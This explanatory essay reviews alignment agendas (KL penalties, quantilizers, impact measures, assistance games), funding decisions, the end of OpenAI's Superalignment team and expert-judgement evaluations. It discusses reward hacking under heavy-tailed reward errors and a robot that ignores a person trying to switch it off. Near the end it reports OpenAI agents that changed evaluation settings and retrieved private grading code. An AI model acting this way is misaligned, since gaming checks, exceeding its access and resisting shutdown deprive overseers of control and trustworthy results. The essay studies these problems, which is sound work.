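*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists two papers from that year on the limits of the penalty for diverging from the base model. One of them, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, deals with rewards whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. The penalty for favouring an answer grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity. Suppose the base model gives a worthless answer once in a billion times, and the reward wrongly scores it at 10,000. A model that gives this answer 1 per cent of the time gains 100 points of average reward for a divergence of only 0.15. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would give it at most once in ten million times.

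The paper proves that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models in its experiments seemed to have lighter tails, so the result is more a warning about future rewards than a description of the ones tested.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* identifies a weakness in the base model, which only predicts what people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible prediction gives some probability to many kinds of behaviour, including some that no trusted person would choose, so the penalty for these is small. Quantilizers would have the same problem if their trusted distribution were a learned model, because the 1/q bound would be a multiple of the harm done by the model, not by the people it imitates.

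Training in several rounds weakens the penalty further if each round measures divergence from the previous round's model. After k rounds with the same reward, the optimum is π₀·exp(kr/β), up to a constant, so ten rounds are equivalent to one round with a tenth of the penalty. The participant who called the penalty a kind of quantilization recognised this danger, and also warned that developers might drop the penalty, because they had adopted it mainly to stop the model's text from turning into nonsense. When a field absorbs an idea by accident, engineers have no safety reason to keep it once it becomes inconvenient. Some developers have since dropped the penalty, as in DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models.

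You couldn't tell from the inventories that interest in quantilizers has mostly faded. Quantilizers belong under the heading "mild optimisation", which appears in all three editions and seems to be growing. Gavin guessed that two people were working on it in 2023, and the 2025 estimate is 10 to 50. But three of the four publications listed in 2025 are by Roland Pihlakas and colleagues, mostly on goals that, like body temperature, have an ideal range. The fourth is Google DeepMind's work on training models to optimise one step at a time.

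Quantilizers may be worth revisiting for single, high-stakes answers. In 2016 nobody had a good general source of plausible human plans to sample from, but language models now provide an imperfect one. Ranking whole plans is still difficult for agents that take thousands of steps.

### Impact measures

An impact measure makes an AI system pay for changing the world more than its task requires. The system maximises r − λ·d, where d is the size of its side effects and λ is the price it pays for them. In one well-known version, attainable utility preservation, Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the system a set of other goals and compared how well it could pursue them after an action with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing:

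d(s, a) = average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the system's expected performance on goal i if it takes action a in situation s. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer achieve any goal that requires the vase, so it receives a penalty even if nobody specified that vases matter.

The best-known obstacle is choosing what to compare the world with. If the system compares it with its starting state, the system has an incentive to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it, such as people eating their lunch. If the system compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may have an incentive to undo its own good work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could collect its reward and then break the vase, since the vase would have broken without the robot. Comparing one action at a time, as Turner and colleagues did,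 avoids this problem but can miss delayed effects.

The last large advance seems to have come in 2020, when Turner and colleagues reduced side effects in SafeLife, a fairly complex computer game, by adding a single randomly generated goal. Turner then worked on why AI systems might seek power, a question that grew out of this research, and by 2023 Gavin listed Turner under shard theory and activation engineering. Formal work on power-seeking still has its own heading in 2025, with ten publications, so part of the agenda survived by being absorbed into other work.

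Impact measures were supposed to deal with dangers nobody had anticipated, but they have little visible use. Developers mostly limit what AI agents can do through permissions and monitoring, which work best against dangers that somebody has thought of in advance. The difficulty of choosing a baseline for comparison is a plausible reason for losing interest, but it is far from a proof that no good measure exists. Anyone who wanted to revive the agenda would have to ask its former members why they left.

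### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which models a person and a robot as players in a game. Both want the same thing, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to work it out from what the person does. This gives the robot a reason to let the person switch it off.

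Suppose the robot thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, and the person allows only good plans, the average rises to 6. If the person makes mistakes at a rate of e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is still better than going ahead as long as e is below 40 per cent.

The difficulty comes when the robot is nearly certain that its plan is good. If it puts the chance at 99 per cent, going ahead is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, where e is the person's error rate, so it will wait only for a person who is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. That is reasonable if the robot's certainty is justified, but a robot with a wrong model of how people's behaviour reflects their wishes can become certain of the wrong goal and then ignore the person trying to stop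 it. The participant who confirmed that the idea was largely abandoned gave this as the main difficulty.

The inventories suggest that "abandoned" is too strong. Researchers now usually call these games assistance games, and the 2025 edition lists five publications under that heading. One of them, *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build things in Minecraft while working out what they wanted. This is far from controlling a powerful AI system, but it is an advance on the very small problems researchers could solve in 2016.

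Anyone who looks only at the leading AI companies could easily miss this work. Gavin described reinforcement learning from human feedback as an "industrialised" form of reward learning, the broader subject that includes assistance games. It usually trains one model of what people want and treats that model's scores as correct. This leaves out the uncertainty about the goal that gave the robot in an assistance game a reason to let a person switch it off.

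## Funding, hiring and expert judgement in alignment

Research on assistance games has survived partly because it had funding and a research centre. In 2016, the year Russell and his colleagues proposed the original idea, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new centre under Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Few alignment agendas have had such secure support. A handful of funders and employers decide how many people can work on most other agendas, so an agenda can end because they stop funding it or hiring for it, even if nobody has argued that it is wrong.

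Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the field's main charitable funder. It published reasons for its early grants, so outsiders can judge those grants more easily than a company's hiring.

### The early grants

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.50 million |
| Russell's centre at Berkeley | 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.11 million |
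| OpenAI | 2017 | $30,000,000 | 3 years | $10.00 million |
| Two universities in Montreal | 2017 | $2,400,000 | 4 years | $0.60 million |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley | 2017 | $1,450,016 | 4 years | $0.36 million |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| MIRI | 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million |

Open Philanthropy was unusually thorough in making its first decision on MIRI. MIRI chose five recent results in agent foundations for review. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers whether such work mattered for safety and how quickly it was advancing, and asked eight outside academics only about the progress. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours studying the research. Most reviewers found the results competent but not impressive, though one paper stood out. The advisers compared the whole output to what a bright doctoral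 student might produce alone in one to three years. They also doubted that the research would help much with safety, especially if deep learning led to very powerful AI within two decades.

The funder therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000 instead, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It gave that much because it might have misjudged the research, because it wanted a variety of approaches, and because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem before almost anyone else. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far.

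Before the reviews, MIRI predicted that however well its research was going, reviewers would probably not be impressed unless they had time for much longer discussions. If MIRI was right, the lukewarm reviews were almost no evidence about the quality of the research, since reviewers would have responded the same way to good and bad work.

A year later, a leading machine learning researcher with an interest in safety sent Open Philanthropy a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy renewed its support early and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but the funder had become more confident that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable.

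One expert's enthusiasm can be weak evidence that a piece of research is useful. Suppose the research would excite one expert in ten whether or not it was useful. A funder who asked ten experts would then have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one enthusiast. A single favourable review is stronger evidence if the funder chose the reviewer in advance and would have published a negative review too.

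Open Philanthropy (2017) gave OpenAI $30 million and expected most of the benefit to come from the resulting partnership, not from the research the money paid for. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and another member would oversee safety and governance. The funder thought OpenAI would be extraordinarily important if very powerful AI arrived within twenty years, and that a close relationship would be useful in many situations nobody could plan for. The size of the grant is therefore a poor guide to what the funder thought of OpenAI's research.

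Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant helped OpenAI more by showing approval of it as a safety organisation than by providing money. The money may have mattered too, though. OpenAI launched with pledges of $1 billion but, according to a TechCrunch report, received only $133 million in donations. The grant equals about 23 per cent of that amount.

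### Did the money follow prestige?

In his 2026 history of the field, Richard Ngo accuses Karnofsky of sizing grants by the recipients' conventional prestige. Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 but took the risk from AI seriously only after well-known people endorsed a book about it. Ngo thinks the funder should then have given generously to the people who had been right early, but it gave most of its money to universities and OpenAI.

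Ngo's figures are mostly accurate, but some of his comparisons are misleading:

- He says that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, received twice as much in 2015 as MIRI did in 2016. It received 2.4 times as much. But according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), the $1,186,000 was to help pay for proposals from other researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* explains that promising proposals would otherwise have gone without money.
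- He says that Russell received ten times as much as MIRI. The total was eleven times as large, but Russell's grant covered five years and MIRI's covered one. Per year, Russell received 2.2 times as much.
- He says that MIRI received less than 10 per cent of the money for AI safety in 2017. With his estimate of almost $10 million for university groups, MIRI's share was about 8.6 per cent.
- He calls MIRI's first grant to a significant extent a "participation grant", a payment for the time its staff had spent on the review. The funder did give this as a reason, but said it would not have justified the whole sum.

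Ngo also leaves out Open Philanthropy's later grants to MIRI. Open Philanthropy added to its support in 2019 and gave a further $7,703,750 in 2020, an amount set by combining the judgements of a committee. MIRI's four grants total $14.6 million, almost half of what OpenAI received.

Prestige did matter, partly by design. Open Philanthropy (2017) called Yoshua Bengio's Montreal group one of the world's foremost deep learning laboratories. It wanted its grant to Levine and Dragan to encourage top researchers to work on safety, although each would spend only about a fifth of their time on the project. It also recorded a forecast for Russell's centre that it could check later, giving a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. Recording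 a forecast was good practice, but this one could have come true without the centre making AI any safer.

Ngo also objects to one of Dewey's 2017 reasons for thinking MIRI was about the right size, which was that agent foundations had "not gained much support among AI researchers" and so would do little to bring new people into the field. Ngo sees this as deferring to people who did not yet believe in the risk. But a funder who wants to recruit AI researchers has to know what they find interesting, even if their reasons are poor. A field built this way could, however, fill up with people who prefer the work that was already popular.

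It also makes sense to ask outside experts about quality, because an agenda's supporters have a stake in it, and a logician can tell whether a theorem is new and difficult without caring about AI risk. Outsiders are much less reliable on whether the theorem matters. Ngo recalls that when he joined DeepMind in 2018, most of the researchers he met thought the company's mission of building general AI was eccentric. But when Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI, it asked the academics only about progress and left relevance to advisers who already took the risk seriously, so Ngo's charge is weaker on this point than he suggests.

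The advisers, however, were few and closely connected. Two of the four who assessed MIRI, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI by the time Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that both also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Amodei had also helped to review the proposals in 2015. When the same few people advise on several grants, any mistake they share is likely to affect all of those grants. These ties do not prove bias, and Christiano was the most hopeful of the advisers about MIRI.

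Open Philanthropy planned to review its grant to OpenAI in detail after three years and assess whether OpenAI was reducing the risks from AI. Someone who later searched for a published review found none. Deciding in advance what to assess was sensible, but outsiders can learn from the review only if it is published.

### Why people choose tractable problems

Researchers, as well as funders, may cause a field to drift towards work that yields results quickly. Wentworth (2024) argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

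Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate and soon has small results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Researchers can end up concentrated on Bob's problem even if nobody believes it is more important. Suppose 100 people start on each kind of problem, and every year half of those on the hard one leave but only a tenth of those on the easy one do. After five years, about 3 people are left on the hard problem and 59 on the easy one.

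Wentworth adds that people who glimpse the hard part of a problem tend to flinch, turn to something simpler, and justify the switch afterwards. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community largely separate from the existing field.

The model explains how a field could neglect hard problems, but Wentworth openly assumes that this has happened. He also accepts that the easy problems might be the right ones. Bob is a doubtful example, because complexity theorists have since removed some of the obstacles that debate faced in 2020. If Bob had left then because he saw how hard the problem was, it might have been too early.

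In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one researcher put more of the blame on employers. AI companies do safety work that needs a lot of engineering, so they hire excellent engineers, who are good at making immediate progress on a well-defined problem but have less practice in asking whether it is the right problem. This seems a plausible account of who gets hired, though neither the researcher nor Wentworth offered figures.

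The best reply to Wentworth was that researchers cannot steer an agenda without feedback. Physicists may do well on hard problems because they can learn from experiments when they are wrong. Without experiments, they too can argue for decades, as they have over string theory. Researchers can construct many elegant models of an agent, but most will miss something essential about real AI systems. The critic was half tempted to say that theorists are the ones searching under the streetlight, because mathematics looks rigorous whether or not it applies to anything.

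Someone else pointed out that Darwin and Einstein worked for years without publishable results on their main questions. But Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters in his lifetime and Einstein more than 14,500, so they may have had plenty of criticism from colleagues. Such criticism can help a theorist notice mistakes long before there is anything to test. It doesn't much help a funder, who still has to choose between theorists whose work may look equally unproductive for years.

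A funder who waits for results can also make them less likely. The founder of a small company meant to automate safety research raised $125,000 in 2025 and closed the company in 2026, after Coefficient Giving declined to fund a $1 million budget, saying the founder had too little research experience. The founder thought small grants might do more harm than good if they keep a project going but are too small for it to succeed. The agenda that needed six years of groundwork has a similar problem, since three years of work would produce nothing. But the founder also admitted to building for months without showing anyone, and AI companies had meanwhile released tools that did much of the same work, so Coefficient Giving may well have been right to decline.

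### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

An agenda inside a company depends on the company's other priorities. In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use it to align much more powerful systems. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

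Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the promised share of computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do on safety and said it was committed to doing it.

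Neither side said the research had failed. They disagreed about whether OpenAI had supported it and whether it would continue. Outsiders could have settled much of this disagreement if OpenAI had published how many people and how much computing power the work had before and after May 2024. The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power grows 4.2-fold a year, a rate one critic used, 20 per cent of its initial supply is less than 0.1 per cent of its supply four years later.

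The damage to the agenda was limited because the idea was public and its supporters could find other employers. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to do similar work.

### How well experts judge proposals

Grant decisions and hiring both rely on somebody's ability to recognise promising research. In "TASTE" (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested a similar ability in AI models by asking them to choose between the proposals in 92 pairs of safety proposals where experts had labelled one as better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. In "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE..." (November 2026), Sarah Wang reported a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

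With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 95 tests out of 100. The best model's score is at the edge of that range, and it is even weaker evidence of skill because it was the highest of several. A score a little below chance could also be bad luck. The results nevertheless suggest that AI models that can carry out research are still poor at predicting which proposals experts will prefer.

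Agreement with experts is not the same as being right about which research will succeed. Suppose that one of the two proposals in each pair really is better, and that a person and the expert label agree 77 per cent of the time:

- In the 23 per cent of pairs where they disagree, exactly one of them is right.
- In the other 77 per cent, they are either both right or both wrong.
- Their average accuracy is therefore at least 11.5 per cent, if they are wrong whenever they agree, and at most 88.5 per cent, if they are always right when they agree.

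If two experts have the same accuracy a and make their mistakes independently, they agree at a rate of a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 0.77 then implies that a is about 87 per cent. But experts who read the same papers and work for the same few organisations probably share many of their mistakes, and an AI model that learned to match them perfectly would learn those mistakes too.

Checking the experts' judgements against later results would be better, but those results depend partly on the judgements, because a proposal the experts like gets money and staff and is therefore more likely to produce something. A funder could reduce this problem by also supporting a few randomly chosen proposals that it had rated lower, and comparing them with its favourites several years later.

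Surveys have the same weakness. In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 specialists about the importance and tractability of research areas from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security. Tests for dangerous capabilities ranked near the top. Asking about the two separately partly answers Wentworth, because respondents can call a problem important even if it looks very hard.

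But the people who answer a survey are mostly people already paid to do research. Suppose 80 people in a field work on one agenda and 20 on another, and 90 per cent of each group prefers its own. A survey would find 74 per cent support for the larger agenda. If funders had divided the jobs the other way round, the same agenda would have had 26 per cent. A funder who followed such a survey would mainly be repeating earlier funding decisions.

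### Which plans of 2024 paid off

A few researchers have checked how their own earlier judgements turned out. In *Have we already lost?* (2026), Lawrence Chan set out the plan for AI safety as he had understood it in mid-2024. Safety researchers would buy time through companies' voluntary commitments, get useful work out of AI systems that were not yet too dangerous, and use that work to solve the remaining technical and political problems. The alignment methods only had to work until AI systems could double or triple the speed of research. A reader objected that this was one group's plan, not the whole field's.

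Chan helped to propose the commitments but now thinks they are unlikely to hold. Chan also thinks the more ambitious technical agendas, such as mechanistic interpretability and singular learning theory (a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn), have not paid off "in a massive way". But Chan found that improvised, experimental alignment methods had kept working on more capable models than some people expected.

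This is useful evidence about the plan but weak evidence against the ambitious agendas, because almost no research agenda in any field produces huge results within two years. Chan also wrote the review very quickly, early in 2026, and later events have weakened one of its reasons for optimism, which was that Chan had seen no attempts by AI systems to sabotage a laboratory's own processes. According to OpenAI, in July 2026 five of its agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

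Chan's review also describes a change in who makes the decisions. In 2024 Anthropic employed more of the field's talent, weighted by skill, than any other organisation, and Chan believes it now employs the majority. Chan gives no count, and readers replied that many safety organisations are independent of Anthropic, especially in policy. One thought the claim might still be true of technical work, because many of the behaviours worth studying appear only in the largest models. If it is, Anthropic's managers now have more influence than any charity over which technical agendas continue.
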